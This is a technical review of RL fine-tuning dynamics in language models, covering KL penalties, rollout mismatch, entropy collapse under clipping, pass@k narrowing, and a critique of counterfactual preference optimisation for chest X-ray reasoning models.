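A few dozen tokens were enough to add or remove the whole benefit of SimpleRL. At positions with high divergence, the RL model's top token was already among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. However, the base model could not have made these improvements alone, because the experiment used the RL model both to find the positions and to choose the tokens.

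A response can be far from the reference even when few of its positions have changed. The KL of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so 600 changed positions at 0.1 nats each would put a response 60 nats from the reference. Averaged over 3,600 tokens, the same change is only 0.017 nats per token. A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it is per response or per token.

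### Why some developers drop the penalty and others keep it

The experiments on forgetting weaken one argument for the penalty, since RL mostly protected old abilities without it. Another argument is that the penalty limits reward drift, but that concern is smaller when a checker replaces the reward model. Dropping the penalty can also speed up learning, which is why the developers of GLM-5 said they dropped it. Lambert reports that in tests for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe doesn't use a penalty.

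Pu and colleagues argue that whether distance from the reference model is a problem depends on how often training revisits the same tasks. When training passes through a large dataset only once, the problems are always new, so the policy has less opportunity to keep reinforcing the same successful patterns. Pu and colleagues had only 90 tasks from AppWorld, the collection of everyday applications that their agent operates. The agent attempted every task 32 times in each of the 90 training steps, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task.

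They kept a penalty with β = 0.0001. Runs with and without it were almost the same for the first half of training. After about step 70, the run without the penalty stopped improving on the development set at 81.6% of tasks completed, while the run with the penalty reached 87.3%. On the test set, the two runs scored 72.5% and 79.5%, respectively.

By then, more than 99% of training attempts were succeeding. In groups without a failure, only the penalty still produces a gradient, so even such a small penalty matters. This would explain why the runs separated so late.

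The comparison is weaker than it looks from the curves because each kind of run was done only once. The gradient in the run without a penalty had grown to about 47,000 by the last step, compared with 0.014 in the main run. Some of the difference may come from a numerical failure that a second run would have avoided.

Revisiting tasks also can't fully explain Pu and colleagues' choice of β. When they trained another model to repair software, they went through 5,639 tasks about three times and used a penalty 100 times stronger than in AppWorld. They did not report a run without a penalty.

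### Correcting for old rollouts

Rollout mismatch is the trained policy's distance from the policy that generated the current batch, not from the reference model. PPO and GRPO correct for it with the probability ratio (also called the importance ratio).

Suppose the toy policy generates ten rollouts, and one update then changes its probabilities to 0.5 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.2 for D. Its accuracy is now 0.75, but only six of the ten old rollouts are correct. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.25 for A and C, 0.5 for B and 0.67 for D. Multiplying each old rollout's score by its ratio gives an average of 6 × 1.25 / 10 = 0.75, which matches the expected accuracy of fresh rollouts.

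This exact correction is impractical for long responses. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if each token becomes 1% more likely, a 1,000-token response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. PPO and GRPO instead use each token's ratio separately and clip it. This leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected, because it ignores how the change in policy affects the probability of the preceding tokens.

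Clipping can also react to the wrong tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the probability has risen by only 0.0009. Lambert describes a 2026 method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses the amount of probability moved instead of the ratio to decide which tokens to ignore. He thinks mismatch with the sampling policy has become a more pressing problem for agents than distance from the reference model. In TMax, instability did not occur in tasks with fewer than five turns and increased beyond ten.

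### Testing the four causes

Pu and colleagues avoid the correction by making one update per batch, which is one of their four remedies for policy drift. They tested the remedies by removing each in turn and retraining from scratch. Two further runs tested parts of their method that concern exploration.

| Change to the full method | Test score (%) | Difference | Final token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
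| None | 79.5 | | 0.217 |
| Reward for partial success | 77.7 | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 74.1 | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 | 0.036 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 | 0.156 |

The largest drop came from using two updates per batch. This result supports Pu and colleagues' recipe, but it doesn't show that the mismatch from old rollouts caused the drop. The KL between the sampling policy and the updated policy averaged only 0.00016 nats in that run, and clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens. The change also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, and Pu and colleagues say the experiment cannot separate these effects.

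This run had the same KL penalty as the main run, but its entropy fell as low as in the run without one. A penalty of this strength may help under some conditions, but it does not guarantee that the policy stays broad.

The drop with eight attempts reflects a lack of useful comparisons. GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures within each group. If the agent completes a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain that mixture, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Training with the smaller groups also used a quarter as many attempts in total, so the 16.4-point drop includes the effect of less data.

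Pu and colleagues estimate that the test scores have a standard error of about half a point. The estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which they could not measure because they ran each setting only once. They treat their result on partial rewards as only suggestive.

The software that ran the tasks mattered more than any of these choices. Similar runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before Pu and colleagues fixed faults that could silently corrupt the environment, and comparable recipes reached 73 or 74 afterwards. Someone who saw only the earlier curves could easily have blamed the training algorithm.

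### What the category takes for granted

Calling distance from the reference "drift" suggests that the model should stay close to the reference. This is reasonable for abilities the model already had, which developers want to preserve, but less reasonable for the task they are trying to improve. In the toy case, 30% of the reference model's responses are D, which is wrong, and the distance grows when training removes them. The measured distance also depends on when developers replace the reference. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, replacing the reference every 400 steps reset the distance to zero without changing the policy.

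The category also treats parameter updates as the source of change. If the prompts and the reference stay fixed, the KL divergence changes only when the policy's parameters do. The reward and the rollouts determine the direction of each update, so the cause lies in the training process. Yang and colleagues' phrase "environmental or data-centric factors" describes that cause poorly.

Parameter updates do not explain everything in this section. Rollout mismatch can occur before any update, when the generation and training software compute different probabilities from the same parameters. In the swaps by Meng and colleagues, replacing a few dozen tokens per answer removed the benefit of SimpleRL without changing either model's parameters.

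## Why do entropy and diversity collapse?

Token-level entropy often falls close to zero early in RFT, even when a checker scores the answers accurately. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, with no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last two thirds of training added less than 7% of the improvement.

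One explanation for the plateau is that a policy that nearly always picks the same token stops trying new solutions. This explanation assumes that token entropy is a good measure of how many different solutions a policy tries.

### Token entropy and variety among responses

The entropy of a response is the sum of the entropies at each token, averaged over the policy's responses. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 485 million responses. A policy with collapsed token entropy can therefore still write a huge number of different texts, though most of the differences may be trivial.

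Suppose one model chooses between two methods with equal probability at the first token, then writes a fixed solution of 1,000 tokens. Its average entropy is 0.0007 nats per token. Another model always uses the same method but chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at 100 of the 1,000 positions. Its average entropy is 0.069 nats per token, a hundred times higher, even though it uses only one method.

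In practice, entropy and the diversity of responses tend to move together. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a strong positive correlation between them during training. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". So some of the entropy is at points where the method can change, but we can't tell how much from the average entropy.

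### One update with an accurate reward

The toy case shows how a policy can narrow when the reward is perfect. Give each response a logit, an adjustable number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Without a KL term, the exact policy gradient changes each logit by the response's probability times its advantage, multiplied by a learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, a single update gives:

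| | Probability | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 0.400 | +0.4 | +0.16 | 0.455 |
| B (wrong, persuasive) | 0.100 | −0.6 | −0.06 | 0.091 |
| C (correct, rare) | 0.200 | +0.4 | +0.08 | 0.210 |
| D (wrong) | 0.300 | −0.6 | −0.18 | 0.243 |

Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.25 nats. A's logit rises twice as much as C's because A is twice as common, so the ratio of A's probability to C's rises from 2.00 to 2.17. This ratio keeps growing as long as any wrong answers remain.

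The KL-regularised optimum, by contrast, keeps the original ratio of two to one. Without the KL term, nothing pulls the policy back towards it.

Real training is more likely to suppress C because it uses a limited number of rollouts. A group of eight has a 17% chance of containing no C. When that happens and the update rewards A, the logits of all the other responses go down, including C's. If C's probability falls to 2%, about 85% of groups will miss it, so training rarely has a chance to raise it again.

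### How one token changes entropy

Wang and colleagues derive the effect of an update on the entropy at a single position. Suppose training raises the logit of token k by a small amount ε. Its probability p_k rises by ε · p_k · (1 − p_k), and every other token i loses ε · p_i · p_k, so the others lose probability in proportion to what they had. For small changes δp that sum to zero, the change in entropy is −Σ log p_i · δp_i. Substituting gives

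ΔH ≈ −ε · p_k · (H + log p_k)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers the entropy H if the token's probability p_k is above e^(−H), and raises it if p_k is below. If A, B, C and D were four possible next tokens, the threshold would be 0.278. Raising the logit of A or D, which are above the threshold, would lower the entropy, and raising the logit of B or C, which are below it, would increase the entropy.

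An actual policy-gradient update also changes the logits of the tokens that the policy did not sample. Write S_k for p_k · (H + log p_k), and α for the learning rate times the probability ratio times the advantage. The change after sampling token k is then

ΔH ≈ −α · (S_k − average S)

where the average is over the policy's own distribution. In the toy case, average S is 0.042, and the expected contributions at a learning rate of 1 are:

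| | S minus average S | Advantage | Contribution to entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.104 | +0.4 | −0.017 |
| B | −0.144 | −0.6 | −0.009 |
| C | −0.108 | +0.4 | +0.009 |
| D | −0.019 | −0.6 | −0.003 |

The total is −0.020 nats, but the update in the previous table lowered entropy by 0.031 nats. The figures differ because the step is too large for the approximation to be accurate. Real steps are much smaller.

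If the advantages were unrelated to which token the policy sampled, the contributions to the change in entropy would cancel on average. Entropy falls here because rewarding A lowers it more than rewarding C raises it, and penalising B and D lowers it further.

Cui and colleagues express the same idea as a covariance. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. They found that this covariance stayed mostly positive during training, which explains why entropy fell steadily. *CE-GPPO* (2025) shows that under an ordinary policy gradient, the logit change is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage. Wang and colleagues object that the covariance requires advantages for unsampled tokens, which most RFT algorithms can't easily estimate. Their formula needs only the sampled token's advantage.

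They also tested the sign of S by removing updates. In rewarded responses, ignoring tokens with positive S made entropy rise out of control, while ignoring tokens with negative S made it fall continuously. The effects were reversed in penalised responses. This is good evidence that S identifies which updates raise and lower entropy, and doesn't just correlate with them.

### Does better performance cost entropy?

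Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve relates a model's score R on validation problems to its entropy:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have entropy H, and the score rises linearly as this number falls. At zero entropy, the number is one and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. If a is 10 points, a policy with 0.02 nats of entropy left can gain only about 0.2 more points. The formula fitted more than 200 measurements with only these two constants, and it was also used to predict the rest of a run from its early part.

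They interpret this as the policy trading entropy for performance. The fit alone is weak evidence for that, because entropy and performance both change quickly at first and slowly later, and two such quantities will often lie on a smooth curve even if neither limits the other.

Jin, Gao and colleagues tested this by using an entropy bonus to keep the policy's entropy close to its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and finished higher than in the run where entropy collapsed (34.0% against 31.4%). So a model can improve without losing entropy. They also found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied between tasks, from −0.89 for programming to 0.05 for AIME 2025 and +0.63 for following instructions.

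Lowering entropy isn't enough to improve performance either. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether answers were correct. The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy here, but entropy did change, because the formula leaves out clipping and higher-order effects. Some Qwen, Llama and QwQ models improved, but the researchers conclude that neither clipping nor lower entropy caused the gains.

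Cui and colleagues limit their formula to training without intervention, and report that their own methods for controlling entropy improve performance. The curve is best read as a description of a standard run, and its ceiling as a prediction for such runs only.

### What clipping does

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. When the token's advantage is positive, the algorithm stops raising its probability once the ratio passes 1 + ε_high. When the advantage is negative, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are commonly 0.2.

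The upper limit hardly affects common tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper clip therefore mainly holds back rewarded rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. The lower clip limits how far penalties can reduce a rare token's probability, for example from 0.01 to 0.008. *BAPO* (2025) notes that a clipped token contributes nothing to the change in entropy, so the limits determine which tokens affect entropy.

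*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. With both clipping limits at 0.2, the upper clip had the larger effect, so entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy further, and tightening the lower limit raised it.

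They then checked the result with true rewards and a standard optimiser. They copied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after one update and gave the copies the same second update, with neither clip, one clip, or both. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. These are changes from a single update, and a run has hundreds or thousands.

The directions of this bias depend on how language models distribute probability. At most positions, one token gets most of the probability. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Clipping had no such bias in a model with random initial parameters, which spreads its probability almost evenly.

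Clipping causes only part of the collapse. When Park and colleagues switched off the upper clip, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with true rewards, though by less than with the clip on. They attribute this remaining fall to the reward suppressing wrong solutions.

Doing more updates on each batch of rollouts strengthens the effect of clipping, whether it lowers or raises entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues report an entropy of 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. When they raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28, entropy increased during training, and increased faster with more updates per batch.

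### Rewarded tokens and overconfidence

Jin, Gao and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. A policy mostly samples tokens that are already probable, so rewarding them makes them more probable still, while penalising them moves probability to alternatives. Entropy was 0.018 nats in their standard run, 0.015 in a model trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.884 in one trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

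However, the argument works only if the penalised tokens are common. Penalising a rare token pushes probability back to the dominant one. In the toy case, rewarding A and C lowers entropy by 0.008 nats overall, and penalising B and D lowers it by 0.012, because neither wrong response is dominant. Penalties also matter in language models, where Wang and colleagues slowed the decline in entropy by removing the tokens with the most extreme effects on it, mainly from penalised responses.

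Collapse also occurs alongside overconfidence. Before training, Jin, Gao and colleagues' model generally assigned higher probabilities to correct responses than to wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds of response were more probable and the gap between them was narrower, so the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. The problem was worst when they rewarded low entropy and became milder as they increased a bonus for high entropy. This suggests a link between entropy and calibration, though both could also depend on how strongly training reinforces each response.

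### Remedies and their measured effects

All the main remedies protect updates that raise entropy or weaken those that lower it:

- Raising the upper clip, as in the DAPO recipe, lets rare tokens gain more from a reward.
- An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. A fixed multiple is hard to choose, since too small a value does nothing and too large a value makes entropy shoot up. The adaptive version increases the multiple when entropy is below a target and reduces it otherwise.
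- Reweighting multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a number between 0 and 1. In the version by Jin, Gao and colleagues, this number falls by 0.05 at each step when entropy is below 0.2 nats, and rises by 0.05 when it is not.
- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both by Cui and colleagues, target tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov ignores a small random selection of them, and KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on those with the highest values.

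Jin, Gao and colleagues compared these remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on mathematics with four updates per batch. In the table, accuracy is the average over 64 sampled responses to each problem, and "other tasks" means programming and following instructions.

| | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: pass@64 | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
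| Before training | | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Raised upper clip | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 | 50.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |

Every remedy raised entropy at least tenfold, but in mathematics average accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, while pass@64 rose by 2 to 5 points. On the other tasks, every remedy did worse than standard GRPO on both measures. Some of these differences will be noise, because each AIME has only 30 problems and solving one more raises its pass@64 by 3.3 points.

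The simplest remedy may be to reuse rollouts less. With one update per batch and no other change, pass@64 in mathematics was 74.4 and accuracy was 44.1, about as good as with the special methods. Choosing the right tokens to ignore may also matter less than it seems. Ignoring a few random positive-advantage tokens gave an accuracy of 44.9, almost the same as Clip-Cov, though pass@64 was lower, at 73.1.

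Gains were larger in other experiments. According to verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 45.8 to 52.2, while raising the upper clip gave a score of 47.2. The average gain at 7 billion parameters was only 2 points. Larger models may have more to gain from exploration, which would fit the small effects in the table above.

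When Wang and colleagues removed tokens with extreme values of S, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 52.95 to 61.92 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 48.03 to 49.65 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Park and colleagues switched off the upper clip and got a result closer to the one in the table. Over three runs, average pass@32 rose from 53.5 to 58.5, while average accuracy rose only from 38.0 to 38.2.

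Replay, which trains again on stored rollouts, can also delay collapse, even though extra updates on old rollouts speed it up. In *Headroom-Drift Replay*, Park and Chang (2026) select which groups of rollouts to reuse. They skip a group if its tokens' probabilities have changed too much since the policy generated it, and rank the rest by headroom. A token with probability p has headroom 1 − p if its advantage is positive and p if its advantage is negative. At similar training scores, their run with replay entered the low-entropy phase later than one that used more fresh rollouts.

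Choosing groups by headroom may explain this. Headroom is high for rare tokens that received a reward and for common tokens that received a penalty, and updates on both tend to raise entropy. Park and Chang designed headroom to measure how much the policy could still learn from a group, not to control entropy, so the effect on entropy would be incidental.

Too much entropy can also hurt performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse performance when entropy collapsed, and also when it grew very large, because a very random policy seldom produces a solution worth learning from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In another run, Clip-Cov helped at first, but response length later collapsed.

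### Does RL narrow what a model can solve?

Average accuracy can rise while a model stops being able to solve some problems at all. Pass@k shows this better, because one correct response in k is enough. If each response has a probability p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and RL changes these figures to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 33% to 48%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 98% for the base model and 53% for the trained model. The trained model does better with one or two attempts and worse with three or more.

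Park and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether this happens in practice. Yue and colleagues (2025) and others found that pass@k declines during RLVR, and took this as evidence that training narrows the range of reasoning a model can explore. On this view, RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. *ProRL* (2025), however, reports that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *ProRL* used a raised upper clip and a KL penalty, both of which can slow the loss of entropy, so the conflicting results may partly reflect different ways of training.

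The comparison by Jin, Gao and colleagues supports that explanation, at least for mathematics. These are their pass@64 scores for the same model before and after training:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, four updates per batch | GRPO, one update per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
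| Minerva | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.2 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 80.5 | 70.4 | 72.9 |

Pass@64 fell on three of the five mathematics benchmarks with four updates per batch, but rose on all five with one update. The narrowing in mathematics under RL was therefore avoidable in these experiments.

The results were different on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. Average accuracy rose in all 19 versions of the training, from 22.7% to between 28% and 34%, but pass@64 fell in all of them, from 80.5% to between 61% and 73%. The model got better at following instructions on average, but it failed all 64 attempts on more of them. Keeping token entropy high didn't prevent this. The version with the highest entropy, 0.884 nats, had a pass@64 of 62.1%, well below the 70.4% of the standard run, which had almost no entropy left.

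Wang and colleagues (2026) also found gains in mathematics. Standard GRPO raised their 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 36.7 to 50.0, and stabilising entropy raised it to as much as 56.7. Stabilising entropy also reduced the number of problems that the model always solved or always failed. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison is not with a base model.

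A higher pass@32 does not prove that the model learned anything new. If its chance p of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, although the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Testing whether the base model can solve a problem at all takes far more samples, but with very large k, a model can also pass by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. A base model that guesses widely could therefore look more capable than it is, unless someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

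There are two separate disagreements. The first is over whether training makes some solutions too rare to find, and the answer depends on the recipe and the task. The second is over whether training can teach solutions that the base model never had, which experiments with 32 or 64 samples can't settle.

### When is low entropy harmless?

Some entropy is lost because training removes wrong answers. In the toy case, removing B and D while keeping A and C at two to one lowers entropy from 1.28 to 0.64 nats. Losing C as well would lower it to zero. Someone who wants one correct answer to this prompt would not notice the loss of C, but it would matter if C's method were the only one that worked on a harder problem.

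Low entropy can even help when there is no checker. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that uses negative token entropy as the reward, so the reward is higher when the model is more certain. This can raise accuracy if the model's most likely answer is usually right. Suppose the most likely answer is correct on 60% of problems and has a probability of 0.6 on each of them. On the other 40%, the most likely answer is wrong and the correct one has a probability of 0.3. Average accuracy is 48%. If the model became completely certain of its most likely answer on every problem, accuracy would rise to 60%.

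But it would now fail every time on the other 40% of problems. Before sharpening, eight attempts at any one of those problems would have included a correct answer 94% of the time, and a checker could have rewarded it. Sharpening is therefore less of a problem at the end of training than at the start, when the model can still learn a lot from occasional successes.

It is also safer when the model is well calibrated. Cui and colleagues think that policies can benefit from their own confidence early in training, because probable responses tend to be correct. The results on overconfidence suggest that this becomes less true as entropy collapses.

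### Collapse under a perfect reward

In the toy case, probability still shifts from C to A even though the reward is accurate and the prompt never changes. In the random-reward experiments, entropy fell even though the reward favoured no answer. Collapse in this category is therefore attributed to the training method: its objective, response sampling and clipping.

Without ties, the objective can favour a single response even with a KL penalty. Suppose C is slightly worse than A, and an accurate reward gives A 1.00 and C 0.99. At β = 0.04, the optimal KL-regularised policy produces A 2.6 times as often as C. At β = 0.001, it produces A about 44,000 times as often. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about image generators. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring image, if there is exactly one.

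They also point out that the KL penalty acts only through outputs that the policy samples. Once training has made an image very rare, there are few samples through which the penalty could bring it back. The same would apply to C in a language model.

The training data also have some effect on entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that entropy fell further when they trained on fewer problems, and in most cases further still when they chose a less varied set of the same size. Yet a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000. A varied dataset can slow the collapse, but common correct answers will still tend to become more likely relative to rare ones as long as the update depends on how often the policy samples a response.

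## Is instability inside the reasoning a fourth kind of drift?

Yang and colleagues found that one word in a chest X-ray model's own reasoning can change its diagnosis. This sensitivity to wording is a real weakness, but they found it in a finished model, so it doesn't show that anything drifted over time. They also did not test whether RFT made the model more sensitive. Two other studies offer better candidates for a fourth kind of drift. In one, a model's reasoning and its final answer agreed less often as RL went on. In the other, some models trained with RL wrote reasoning that was harder to follow than that of models trained with SFT.

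### One word in an X-ray report

Yang and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, on the MIMIC-CXR reports. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to five conditions after two equally likely wordings, "lung opacity" and "opacity" (an area that looks too pale).

If we count a probability above 0.5 as a diagnosis, the change of wording reversed three of the five. The probabilities under the two wordings were 0.52 and 0.33 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), 0.53 and 0.37 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and 0.52 and 0.48 for pneumonia. The pneumonia probability changed only slightly but crossed the cut-off. The largest change was for pneumothorax (air around the lung), at 0.41 and 0.05, but the diagnosis stayed the same because both values are below the cut-off.

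The two wordings are also not quite interchangeable, because "lung opacity" is one of the five conditions on the list. A model that writes it has used one of the dataset's own terms, which could reasonably affect its assessment of related lung conditions. It is much harder to see why the wording should affect its assessment of heart size, so the result for cardiomegaly is the most convincing sign of a fault.

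Yang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each part of the input. With "lung opacity", the model attended strongly to relevant areas of the lungs when it wrote "right" and "pneumonia". With "opacity", its attention shrank to isolated spikes at the first point and disappeared from the important areas at the second. They conclude that the reasoning was no longer grounded in the image.

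But the model also wrote a different sentence after the change. The original sentence described a finding in the right middle lobe that suggested pneumonia. The new one described an ill-defined, nonspecific finding at the top of the right lung and didn't mention pneumonia. We would expect attention to move when the model describes a different place. Isolating the effect of the word would require keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

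### Drift between one token and the next

The formal definition starts from how the model writes. It draws each token from π(· | v, l, t_<j), where v is the image, l is the prompt and t_<j is the text so far. At each position, Yang and colleagues consider the text so far, t, together with z, the model's current prediction of the diagnosis. Drift occurs if there is a position i where

P_i(t, z | v) ≠ P_i+1(t, z | v)

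They split this distribution into two factors:

P_i(t, z | v) = P_i(t | v) · P_i(z | t, v)

They call the first factor perception grounding, meaning how the reasoning depends on the image. The second is thinking consistency, meaning how the diagnosis depends on the reasoning and the image. The 2025 definition had the same form but left out the image.

Here i is a position in the text, not a time, though the formula otherwise looks like the definition of concept drift. The parameters stay the same throughout a response. If someone submitted the same X-ray a week later, the model would draw its response from the same distribution.

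Predictions normally change from one position to the next. Suppose a model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.2, then writes that there is air around the left lung, and the probability rises to 0.9. By the definition this is drift, although changing the prediction in the light of a finding is the purpose of the reasoning. If z is the diagnosis that the model will eventually give, probability theory also fixes the average change:

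P(z | text so far) = Σ π(next token | text so far) · P(z | text so far, next token)

where the sum is over all possible next tokens. In the X-ray example, if the two wordings are equally likely, the probability of pneumonia before the model chooses one is the average of 0.52 and 0.48, which is 0.50. It then moves by 0.02 in one direction or the other. The only way to avoid all such movement is for the reasoning to have no effect on the diagnosis.

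The definition therefore needs a standard for which changes are harmful. One option is to compare two texts, t and t′, that mean the same thing, and call the model unstable if P(z | t, v) and P(z | t′, v) are far apart. The X-ray example does roughly this, comparing two wordings at the same position. But the definition compares successive positions in one text, so the example doesn't illustrate it.

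A second option is to measure whether the probability of the correct diagnosis falls as the reasoning continues. This would capture reasoning that goes astray, but it needs a radiologist's diagnosis, whereas the z in the definition is only the model's own prediction.

Thinking consistency has a related problem. While the parameters don't change, P(z | t, v) is a fixed function of the text and the image, so it can't become unstable halfway through a response. At most, it can react strongly to small differences in the text, which is a lack of robustness.

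### How CPO and CPO++ work

Counterfactual Preference Optimization (CPO), the 2025 method, trains the model to prefer a real radiology report to a plausible false one. CPO++, the 2026 version, adds false pairings of reports and images. It has four steps:

1. **Build a knowledge graph.** The model extracts 12 diseases and 53 observable features from the MIMIC-CXR reports. The graph records whether concepts are associated, irrelevant to each other or mutually exclusive.
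2. **Write counterfactual reasoning.** The model writes its reasoning about an image, then replaces important features with others from the graph. In one example, a text that describes consolidation and suggests pneumonia has a counterpart that describes a plate-like opacity and suggests atelectasis.
3. **Find counterfactual images.** The method retrieves X-rays with similar features but different fine details. It shows the model the correct reasoning and asks which image it describes. If the model prefers a wrong image to the right one, that image and the reasoning become a training example of a bad match.
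4. **Train on preferences.** The preferred example is the doctor's report with its own image. The rejected example is either a counterfactual text or a bad match from step 3. The loss is the DPO loss, with the model after SFT as the reference.

CPO had no counterfactual images and used a separate language model to write the counterfactual texts. Yang and colleagues gave that model a real report and the graph, and asked it to write a report in the same format describing a chosen disease. This produced 320,416 counterfactual texts covering 14 conditions. A counterfactual report must not name a disease the patient actually has, which is a risk in MIMIC-CXR because many of its patients have more than one disease.

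The final loss compares whole texts and does not use the position i. It is an ordinary preference loss with carefully chosen negative examples, and describing the problem as drift does not change its form.

With counterfactual images, the loss also no longer follows from the KL-regularised optimum, as it does in DPO. In DPO's derivation, the prompt term cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. Here the image is part of the prompt, and a bad match has a different image from the preferred example, so the two terms need not cancel. The published formula, however, shows the same image on both sides. Training could still teach the model to tell good matches from bad ones.

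Both methods count as RFT only in the broad sense that includes DPO. In CPO++ the model writes some of its own negative examples, but training doesn't score its rollouts with a reward. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether PPO or GRPO would produce the same instability.

### Better diagnoses, and a test with false text

Yang and colleagues tested diagnosis on MS-CXR-T, a set of 1,326 X-ray examples covering five conditions:

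| Accuracy (%) | SFT | DPO | CPO | CPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 54.9 | 63.2 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 71.7 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Pneumonia | 70.0 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 95.9 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Oedema | 76.5 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 83.3 |

CPO's gain over DPO comes almost entirely from consolidation and pneumonia. Accuracy on clean questions doesn't measure instability, so the small gain from SFT to DPO doesn't "directly prove", as Yang and colleagues say it does, that DPO is highly vulnerable to drift. The gap between DPO and CPO also has a simpler explanation. According to the project page, the DPO baseline used random negative examples. A random report may differ from the right one in many obvious ways, while a counterfactual report differs in the features that separate one disease from another. Harder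 examples would probably teach better diagnosis whether or not the model had a problem with drift.

In the test of robustness, they inserted counterfactual reasoning into the prompt and varied its share up to 80%. They also trained versions with only one kind of counterfactual:

| Training | Accuracy without interference (%) | Accuracy with 80% interference (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
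| DPO | 76.4 | 46.7 | 29.7 |
| Counterfactual reasoning only | 81.8 | 72.3 | 9.5 |
| Counterfactual images only | 80.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| Both (CPO++) | 83.3 | 78.1 | 5.2 |

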